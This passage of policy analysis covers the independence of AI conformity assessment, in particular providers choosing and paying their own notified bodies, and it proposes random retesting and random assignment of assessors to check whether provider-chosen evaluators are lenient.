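Most of the AI rules are closer to Gujarat's old system, because providers usually choose and pay their notified bodies, and developers choose their evaluators under the Code. American banking regulators have also moved away from formal independence. Their guidance, SR 26-2, gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to reporting lines.

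The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the seven self-assessed areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies. It could ask national authorities to retest a random sample of self-assessed systems from December 2027 and compare the results with the providers' declarations. It could also assign notified bodies at random to some of the biometric systems to see whether assessors that providers choose are more lenient.
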